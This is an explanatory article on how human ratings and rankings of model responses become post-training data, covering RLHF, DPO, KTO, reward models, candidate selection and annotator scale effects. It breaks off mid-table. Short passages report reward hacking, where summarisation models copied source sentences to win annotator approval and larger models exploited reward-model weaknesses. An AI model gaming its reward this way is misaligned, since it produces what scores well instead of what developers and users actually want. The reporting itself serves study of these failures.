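# Rating and ranking model outputs to build training data, and what these signals leave out

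## How human judgements of responses become training data

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it is a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with five similar questions instead of an answer. A second phase, called post-training, trains the model to follow instructions. Some of the data for this phase comes from people who read the model's own outputs and record how good each one is, or which one is best.

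A *prompt* is the text given to a model, and a *response* is one output the model generates for it. An *annotator* is a person whom a developer recruits to judge responses, whereas a *user* comes to the model with a need of their own. The responses to one prompt that an annotator judges form a *candidate set*. The annotator can give each response a *rating*, which is a score on a fixed scale (such as thumbs up or down, or one to seven), or put the responses in order, which is a *ranking*. A ranking of two responses is a *pairwise comparison*.

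Suppose a prompt contains a meeting note and asks for a summary in three sentences. The model generates four responses:

- Response A is accurate but five sentences long.
- Response B is accurate, has three sentences and reads flatly.
- Response C is polished, has three sentences and gives a wrong deadline.
- Response D is vague.

A careful annotator will probably pick B. Someone who doesn't mind the extra length may prefer A, and someone in a hurry who doesn't check the date against the note may well pick C. In each case, the record consists of the prompt, the four texts and the letter of the chosen response. Such data are *ordinal*: they show which response was judged better. *Cardinal* data would also show by how much, in units that can be added, and so would capture *preference strength*. An annotator could also write a *critique*, a statement of what is right or wrong in a response,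 but the basic training procedure has no way to use it.

### Why examples of good answers fall short

Most post-training begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer collects prompts and answers worth imitating, then trains the model to make those answers more probable, word by word. For example, someone writes a good summary of a meeting note, and training makes the model slightly more likely to produce that summary when given the note.

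A dataset of ideal answers written by people contains good summaries but no flawed ones, so it doesn't show that a wrong deadline is worse than a clumsy phrase. The people writing those answers also never see the mistakes that the model being trained makes. Writing is slower than judging, and often harder. Many people who could not write a gripping story can pick the better of two. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends preference data because some "subjective user preferences" are hard to capture with labels or supervised fine-tuning alone.

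A developer could instead write a program to score responses. For summaries, a traditional choice is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. ROUGE could easily rate C above B, since a wrong date changes only a word or two. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human judgement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because such scores are poor stand-ins for what people want. In one experiment, they trained two versions of a model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, the first using an automatic sentiment classifier and the second using 5,000 human choices. Annotators preferred the second version's text 77% of the time.

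### From prompt to trained model

In each trial of *reinforcement learning*, the model generates a response and the response receives a number, called the reward. Training makes responses with high rewards more probable. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the reward comes from human judgements, but almost never directly, because a training run generates far more responses than people could read. Ziegler and colleagues ran about two million trials per model, using between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices.

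The researchers took prompts, such as news articles to summarise, and sampled four responses to each from a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They used four because an annotator has to read the article anyway, and comparing more responses makes better use of that reading. Annotators from the contractor Scale AI then picked the best response. The researchers had also tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Each record held the prompt, the four responses and the annotator's choice. A collection of such records is called a *preference dataset*.

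These records are noisy. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how often or how closely different annotators give the same judgement. On four-way choices, where random guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the contractor's annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts.

Next comes the *reward model*, which takes any prompt and response and returns one number that predicts human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs out of the language model itself, with a new final layer that outputs a number $r$ in place of the next word. They then adjusted it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, in which $x$ is the prompt, the $y_i$ are the candidates and $y_b$ is the one the annotator picked:

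$$P(y_b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1, B at 2, C at 0.5 and D at −1. The formula then gives a 61% chance that an annotator picks B. If the annotator picked C, training raises C's score and lowers the others.

With two responses the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores:

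$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

A difference of 1 gives 73%, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. This assumes that people err at random, and less often as the gap widens. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences, ignoring people's systematic biases can lead to poor inferences about what they prefer. For example, hurried annotators who pick C every time are making a systematic error, and a reward model that fits their choices will give high scores to polished summaries with wrong dates.

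In the last step the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Without some restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what people judged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

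Here $\rho$ is the probability of the response under the original model, $\pi$ is its probability under the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A response that training has made a hundred times more probable incurs a penalty of 4.6$\beta$. On the style tasks, the annotators judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

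The process can also be repeated, with people judging new responses from the partly trained model and the developer retraining the reward model on those judgements. This mattered for summaries but made almost no difference to style.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops both the separate reward model and the trial-and-score stage. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, with the original model as the baseline. The model that maximises the penalised reward above gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. DPO can therefore replace $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$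 in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust $\pi$ directly. It keeps the same assumption about random error. Google Cloud sells tuning on data in which each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

### From game clips to assistants

The method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to a reward function. They showed people two clips of behaviour side by side and asked which was better. The clips lasted one to two seconds, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of such methods. The scoring formula was Bradley-Terry, with the total reward over a clip in place of a response's score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions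 with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to train a complex new behaviour.

Ziegler and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, applied the approach to text. After training on 60,000 human choices, their summarisation models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Annotators preferred these summaries to those from models trained on examples, and even to summaries written by people, but not to the output of a trivial program that copies the first three sentences. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and some annotators may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The models had learned to produce what the annotators rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted.

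In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to the problem in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, using larger models and pairwise comparisons. They also worked much more closely with their annotators, so that the judgements would better match their own idea of a good summary. General assistants followed in 2022. OpenAI first released InstructGPT, for which annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and then ChatGPT in November. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways to collect judgements of quality, describes both RLHF and DPO as now standard tools.

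### Human judgements in 2026

A good deal of post-training now needs no human judge. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the response, for example by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, and the result is used as the reward. This helps only partly with the meeting note, because a program can count the sentences but can't check whether B is too flat to be worth reading.

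The recipe in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) combines the two approaches. Super, the larger model, went through supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards and RLHF, and then took on the skills of several specialised teacher models, including one for alignment. Lightning, the smaller model, had supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards but no RLHF stage. So a usable model can be trained without a separate stage for human judgements.

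NVIDIA gave more detail about an earlier model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It trained the model in one broad stage with verifiable rewards across software engineering, mathematics, search, safety, chat and many other areas, then trained more than ten specialist teachers and distilled them into the final model. It used RLHF to train the chat teacher, and mixed RLHF data into the training of the teacher for instruction-following and factuality to stop it from overfitting to its training tasks.

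The reward in this newer kind of RLHF comes from an AI judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge is a *generative reward model*, a language model that reads a conversation and two responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares every pair of responses that the model in training generates for a prompt. Sixteen responses would make 120 pairs, far more than a developer could pay people to read.

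AI judges still depend on human judgement, because they learn from records of it. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the judge, a reward model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, to match recorded scores and rankings. The data came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgements, and from votes on a public site where visitors compare chatbots, along with some synthetic safety data.

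NVIDIA argues that a judge that reasons generalises better than a Bradley-Terry reward model and so reduces *reward hacking*, in which training finds responses that score highly without being any better. But while working on *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, and that substantial failures remained even with this type of judge. It responded by building a bigger judge from Ultra itself. NVIDIA also used a judge of this type to choose Ultra's supervised chat examples, sampling several responses from another company's model and keeping the best, so human preferences indirectly shape even the examples that training starts from.

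Where no automatic check exists, the other big source of reward is written rubrics, and *JudgmentBench* describes rubrics and preferences as the dominant forms of supervision there. A *rubric* is a set of criteria for a particular prompt. For the meeting note, it might ask whether the summary has three sentences and whether the deadline is right, in which case C fails on a specific criterion. People do not seem to be very good at writing general criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), general rubrics defined by people predicted human preferences at close to chance. Rubrics that a model generated for each question did much better, and that model's main training signal was agreement with human comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also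 uses a dataset of pairwise comparisons, to train both the rubric writer and the judge.

The companies behind the best-known assistants disclose much less than NVIDIA. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company uses data platforms to engage workers who help improve its models through "preference selection" and other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data in a summary for Gemini, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses the same wording. These statements show that human preferences play some part, but they don't give amounts or methods. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, a university assessment of the company's openness, lists how Google acquires its data as "Not disclosed". NVIDIA's recipes are better documented, but they are weak evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude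 or Google trains Gemini.

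## Choosing which responses people judge

Annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown. In the meeting-note example, A runs to five sentences, B reads flatly, C has the wrong deadline and D is vague. No candidate is accurate, well written and three sentences long, so annotators can't choose such a summary, and the data will contain no comparison in which it beats B.

The gap also distorts what a reward model learns from the choices people do make. B differs from C in having the right deadline and duller prose. If annotators pick B every time, a reward model can fit their choices by raising the score for correct dates, dull prose, or both. Comparing B and C with a response E, which is C with the right deadline, would separate the two qualities, because E differs from C only in the date and from B mainly in the prose. An annotator who could edit C would supply E in a few seconds,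 but one who can only pick a letter depends on whoever assembled the candidate set to include it.

### Prompts, models and randomness

Developers choose the prompts before the responses, and that choice limits the dataset in the same way. They can draw prompts from an existing collection. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used 202,000 prompts that Google DeepMind uses for post-training. Annotators can also write their own prompts, which brings in real needs. But if everyone asks something different, nobody can tell whether two people disagree or just had different questions.

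*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment. The researchers had a model generate 1,146 English prompts, which translators put into the dataset's other languages, and annotators then added their own prompts. The instructions for the generated prompts excluded politics and health, so these shared prompts give no evidence about how people disagree on those subjects.

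The next choice is which models write the responses. Candidates from the model in training show the mistakes it makes, while candidates from several models usually cover a wider range of quality. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) used five models of varying ability for each prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 models from 12 families.

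A wide gap in quality between paired responses isn't enough by itself. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a method that needs no judge. They always paired a response from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and assumed that the large model's response was better. Fine-tuning on these pairs with DPO worked very well, but a reward model trained on them improved its benchmark score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for one trained on random pairs from the whole pool. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison involved the same two models.

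Random sampling also adds variety. If the developer always takes the most probable next word, the model writes the same response every time, so there is nothing to compare. Asghari and colleagues sampled from the five most probable options at each step. A more common control is *temperature*. At zero the model takes the top option, at one it samples according to its own probabilities, and higher temperatures give unlikely options a greater chance. But the wording can vary while the message stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of zero, 0.5 and one, and found that more randomness did not reliably widen the range of values in the responses.

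Then there is the number to show. One ranking of five responses implies ten pairwise comparisons, and Haldar and colleagues argue that it holds much more information than a single comparison. Every extra response takes time to read, though, and four is the usual maximum. Suppose a model writes a certain kind of answer with probability $p$. The chance that $k$ independent samples include at least one is

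$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model gives an answer one time in twenty, that answer will appear at least once in four samples 19% of the time, and in sixteen samples 56% of the time. Sixteen responses take little compute to generate but a lot of a person's time to read.

### Candidates that hide differences between people

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether ordinary sampling offers people the answers they want. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60, such as a request for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four responses to each. One of the four was a model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

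The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had an AI judge place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out every case where someone picked the default answer, so it may overstate how badly the models' usual answers suit people. Still, ordinary sampling usually missed traditional and survival answers. At a temperature of one, four responses from the same model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a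 survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models.

The models could write such answers. When the researchers asked one model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the request named neither value. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, meaning that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

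To see how this affects training, they built three datasets that differed only in their candidate responses. The prompts came from PRISM, an earlier collection in which 1,500 people talked to 21 models about subjects they chose. An AI judge labelled the response that better matched a target value, and the researchers trained models on those labels. The table shows results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each figure is how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no shift towards the target.

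| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, asked for varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Candidates from one model asked for varied responses worked better than candidates from 21 models that were not asked for them. But when the researchers skipped training and put ten preferred answers in the smaller model's prompt, the varied candidates reached 43% on survival values, against 49% for the 21-model set. This experiment also used no human preferences, since an AI judge both labelled the data and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues consider the case for their remedy weaker than the case against ordinary sampling, because they measured only these two scales.

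In practice, a developer also has to know what kind of variety is missing before asking for it. None of the meeting-note candidates combines good prose with a correct date, so asking for diverse values would not produce summary E.

The full Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied responses and one default response. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagreed. If all four responses were secular, religious and secular annotators could appear to agree, and any pooled result would reflect that false agreement.

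### Why collection happens in rounds

Even a good candidate set becomes outdated, because training changes the model's output. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains that the output moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Suppose training on the meeting-note judgements eliminates wrong deadlines and vague summaries. The new summaries may then differ mainly in whether they put the key decision first, which the old comparisons don't cover.

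So developers go back to annotators with new responses. In runs that collected new judgements during training, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times after its initial training. They requested judgements fastest at the start, scheduling three-quarters of those that remained after the first batch for the first half of training.

Anthropic described a slower cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It trained the best model it could, had crowdworkers compare that model's responses, and used the new comparisons to train the next one. This added many more examples of high-quality responses, which should help a reward model distinguish a good response from a slightly better one. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits repeated rounds with significant improvements in Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

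Anthropic warned that RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so drawing each round's candidates only from the latest model may give annotators a narrower choice every time. The developer must also decide whether to train on judgements from the latest round alone, from all rounds so far, or on a sample from each round.

### Active selection

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, but an annotator may see only one of them. *Active selection* means choosing the pair whose judgement should improve the reward model most.

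Asghari and colleagues chose which pairs of responses to show people by attaching 100 small networks to a reward model. The networks start from different random weights, and each predicts which response in a pair will win. The system shows the pair on which their predictions vary most. Suppose half the networks give B a 90% chance of beating C and the other half give it 10%. One judgement would be strong evidence against one of the halves. If all 100 give B a 50% chance, their predictions already match, and another judgement would change little. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

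This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of a model trained on 200,000 choices between responses from the original, unchanging model. Selection accounts for only part of this more than tenfold reduction. The researchers also updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, and doing this with random pairs already worked much better than collecting all the choices at once. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but that extrapolates far beyond their data.

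The annotators were also simulated. A larger reward model, trained on real human judgements, generated every choice using the Bradley-Terry formula. The choices included random errors, but not the errors people make when they get tired or don't check the date against the note.

Researchers disagree about which pairs to show people. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are the most informative. Melikidze and colleagues instead got their best results by choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their two versions of this method raised fine-tuned models' average benchmark scores by 0.120 and 0.127, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for the most uncertain pairs. These versions could match or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. A pair with a clear winner gives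 DPO a less noisy example to learn from. For reward models, though, uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones, so the best pairs to show depend partly on what the developer is training.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting pairs had no consistent advantage over using random ones. They tested four models of up to seven billion parameters, first choosing prompts on which the model's output was most uncertain and then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. Selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It did help with one fragile two-billion-parameter model, whose general ability sometimes collapsed with random pairs.

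Differences in the candidate responses are a likely reason that looking for large gaps worked in one study and not the other. Melikidze and colleagues could pair strong models with very weak ones, while Oh and colleagues took every response from the model in training, so there were probably fewer large gaps to find. Both teams used AI judges for the labels. For a developer paying human annotators, fresh responses look like the safer choice, and active selection should beat random pairs in a small trial before the developer adopts it.

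### How presentation changes the choice

The same two responses can get different verdicts depending on whether people read or hear them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts from PRISM with two responses each. Some participants read the responses and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. Everyone received the two responses one after the other, rated each from 1 to 100, and then named a winner or a tie. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, which gave about nine ratings per response in each medium.

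Readers and listeners gave the same response the higher average rating on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because nine raters is a small panel and many pairs were close. Agreement rose when one response had a clear lead. The preferred response changed between text and speech for 68% of prompts that depended on the previous turn to make sense, compared with 35% of those that stood alone. The spoken responses were written to be read, so responses written for listening might produce different results. Even so, a developer building a voice assistant can't safely assume that judgements of written responses will hold when the responses are spoken.

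Longer responses clearly earned higher ratings in both text and audio. The effect was about 40% larger in text, though the evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045). This may be because listeners can't skim or easily compare the lengths of two responses. A preference for length could help A, the longer response, beat B even though the prompt asked for three sentences.

Participants also rated the second response somewhat higher, whether they read it or heard it. Nobody saw the responses side by side, so this doesn't settle whether the left or right side of a screen has an advantage. Developers often show text side by side to reduce order effects. They can also shuffle the positions so that one model's responses don't always get the better slot, though individual judgements remain noisy.

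Length is harder to deal with than screen position. If annotators favour longer responses, the reward model can learn to give those responses higher scores, because length is part of the text it scores. The model isn't given a response's position on the screen, so it can't learn to reward position when positions are randomly assigned.

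## Rating each response on a scale

To rate a response, an annotator reads it alongside the prompt, checks it against written guidelines and picks a point on a scale. A thumbs up or down is a two-point scale, which is enough to record whether a response is acceptable. Five- and seven-point scales can separate an adequate summary from an excellent one, but the guidelines have to define every point, or one annotator will give a 5 to a response that another gives a 6.

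Annotators can also score several qualities separately. Stiennon and colleagues had 15 trained annotators score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. If a summary got 7 for coherence and 2 for accuracy, a developer could see what was wrong with it, which would not be clear from a single score of 4.

### HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's rating process in unusual detail and includes the guidelines. The dataset has 10,681 prompts, most of them from a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt has two responses from different sources, mainly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

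| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Mean | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does just what the user wanted | 2.87 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 2.96 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 3.64 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it | 1.70 | 0.43 |
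| Verbosity | As short as possible | Very long for what the prompt asked | 2.00 | 0.55 |

The last two attributes describe style, so a 4 isn't better than a 0.

In one worked example from the guidelines, the prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same answer gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness. By the same logic, summary A should lose about a point for being five sentences long. Annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as missing information, and recorded how confident they were.

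At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, NVIDIA added two more people and kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. NVIDIA handled comparisons the same way in a companion paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), averaging the three closest judgements and rounding to a whole number. Under this rule, scores of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0 become a 3. That works well if the two low scorers were careless, but if the response is summary C, they may be the only two who checked the deadline, and the rule discards their scores.

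The agreement figures in the table are a version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest scores and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, then to 0.79 after NVIDIA dropped prompts on which the remaining scores were still more than two points apart. NVIDIA excluded about half of the annotations in total. The final figure therefore describes judgements selected partly because they agreed, so two annotators picked at random would probably agree less.

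HelpSteer2 also had each annotator score both responses to a prompt in succession, rather than rating each in isolation, because NVIDIA found that this made the scores better calibrated. An annotator who has just given one summary a 3 can use it as a reference point when scoring the next.

### Training a reward model to predict scores

A *regression reward model* learns to predict the scores themselves. NVIDIA's has five outputs, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between each predicted score $\hat{s}_a$ and the score $s_a$ that annotators gave:

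$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}(\hat{s}_a - s_a)^2$$

If annotators gave summary C a 1 for correctness and the model predicts 3, the squared error is 4. If the model predicts 2, the squared error is only 1, so large misses have the most influence on training.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts. NVIDIA used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. It chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Other weights would suit other purposes, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reuses the HelpSteer2 scores to define a range of preferences and test how well models can adapt to each.

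NVIDIA argues that separate scores help with the length problem, because a model that has to predict verbosity on its own can distinguish length from quality. In HelpSteer2, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). But when NVIDIA later trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, the helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0% against 92.4%). Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so scoring both added little information. The extra scores may still be useful for diagnosing or steering a model.

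A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger set of comparisons. NVIDIA partly credits the ratings for the higher score, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and quality control, so this result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the format. Along with the ratings, NVIDIA had collected comparisons of the same responses, which it later released and used to test the two formats more fairly.

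### Training directly on good and bad labels

A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can train a model on them without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation. The name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

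Like DPO, KTO uses the ratio between a response's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. Let $r = \log(\pi/\rho)$. The value of a labelled response is

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

and training adjusts the model to raise it. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count.

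The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the second response in a DPO pair. It is the average of $r$ over the model's own responses, so it measures how far the model has drifted from the original. If training raises the probability of a good response in a blunt way that also increases the drift, $r$ and $z_0$ rise together and the value barely changes, so the model has to learn what is specific to the good response. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt.

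The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so examples with extreme values of $r$ have little effect on training. This protects the model from some mislabelled data, such as an accidental thumbs up on a terrible response. It can also keep the model from learning difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with one to 30 billion parameters. They mostly used existing comparisons, labelling each winner good and each loser bad. To check that KTO wasn't benefiting from the pairs in the original comparisons, they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. In another test they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's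 answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margins of error overlap.

These experiments show that the training method doesn't need pairs. They are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the conversion assumes that the loser of each comparison is bad, when it may be accurate and only too long. The researchers call this assumption naive and expect a better conversion to improve results. They recommend KTO for data that is already binary, especially when one label is much more common, and think DPO will do better on comparisons with little noise or contradiction. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual, also describes KTO as robust to unbalanced labels.

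A developer can also turn scores on a longer scale into labels by calling everything above a chosen threshold good and everything below it bad. The developer can give extreme scores more weight.

### What a rating can record that a ranking can't

Suppose all four summaries of a meeting note had the wrong deadline. A ranking would still put one of them first, and DPO would train the model to favour it over the others. An annotator rating each summary could give all four a thumbs down, and KTO would then train the model to make all of them less likely.

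In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues let annotators comparing two responses choose "Neither response is valid" when both were too poor for a preference to be meaningful. The researchers excluded these judgements, so the reward model never learned from them that both responses were bad.

Ratings can also support one quality threshold for every prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change the preferences it predicts. A response that scores 4 may therefore be worse than a response to a different prompt that scores 2. A regression reward model's scores can't be shifted this way, because the model learns to predict ratings that annotators gave on the same 0-to-4 scale for every prompt. A developer can keep only responses with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3, and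 that threshold will mean roughly the same thing for a meeting note and a poem.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) connect ratings and comparisons in *The Benefits of Diversity*. Their model treats a rating as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one of neutral quality. Everyone's ratings share that neutral point, so responses that nobody compared directly still end up on one scale. Fageot and colleagues also note that a rating often takes a single click, whereas a comparison requires someone to keep two responses in mind.

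### Crowding, unequal steps and drift

All of this depends on a score meaning the same thing each time, and often it doesn't. Even when it does, scores can bunch at the top. The mean coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, which NVIDIA takes as a sign that stronger models no longer struggle to write coherently. Whatever the cause, an attribute can't do much to guide training if nearly every response gets full marks on it.

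*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) found the same crowding in the ratings of Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries. Most of the 15 annotators gave a great many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Either the summaries were very good or the annotators couldn't tell the top scores apart. For factual accuracy, two annotators gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but κ was only 0.50, because people who give mostly 7s often agree by chance.

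Crowded scores produce ties, which NVIDIA had to discard when it converted its helpfulness scores into pairs for DPO. This left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. When annotators compared two responses with equal helpfulness scores, they still consistently favoured one in 45.5% of cases.

Steps on the scale can also be unequal. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a helpfulness score of 3 means the response has some room for improvement, while a 2 means it misses the user's overall goal in some way. The drop from 3 to 2 seems worse than the drop from 4 to 3, but squared error counts both as one point. Averaging has the same flaw, since a 4 and a 2 have the same average as two 3s.

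*Ordinal regression* avoids this assumption during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a four-level scale of user satisfaction, with labels that an AI model inferred from users' follow-up messages. Instead of predicting the score, their reward model predicts the chance that it exceeds 1, the chance that it exceeds 2 and the chance that it exceeds 3. Only the order of the levels matters for these predictions. But reinforcement learning still needs a single number, and the researchers get one by adding the three chances to 1:

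$$R = 1 + P(s>1) + P(s>2) + P(s>3)$$

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7. This is the expected score, so the final step still treats the levels as equally far apart. Work on robots has also moved toward treating people's ratings as ordinal. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that this approach beat an earlier rating-based method, despite large differences between participants.

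An annotator's standards can also change over time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, warns that raters' severity can drift and needs monitoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds that a rating may depend on what the person judged just before, while standard statistical corrections assume it doesn't. For example, B may look excellent after three vague summaries. A developer can detect drift by having annotators rate some earlier responses again, and can shuffle the order of responses so that drift doesn't favour one model.

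### When annotators use the scale differently

Suppose Ann and Ben both rate the four meeting-note summaries from 1 to 7.

| | B | A | C | D | Mean |
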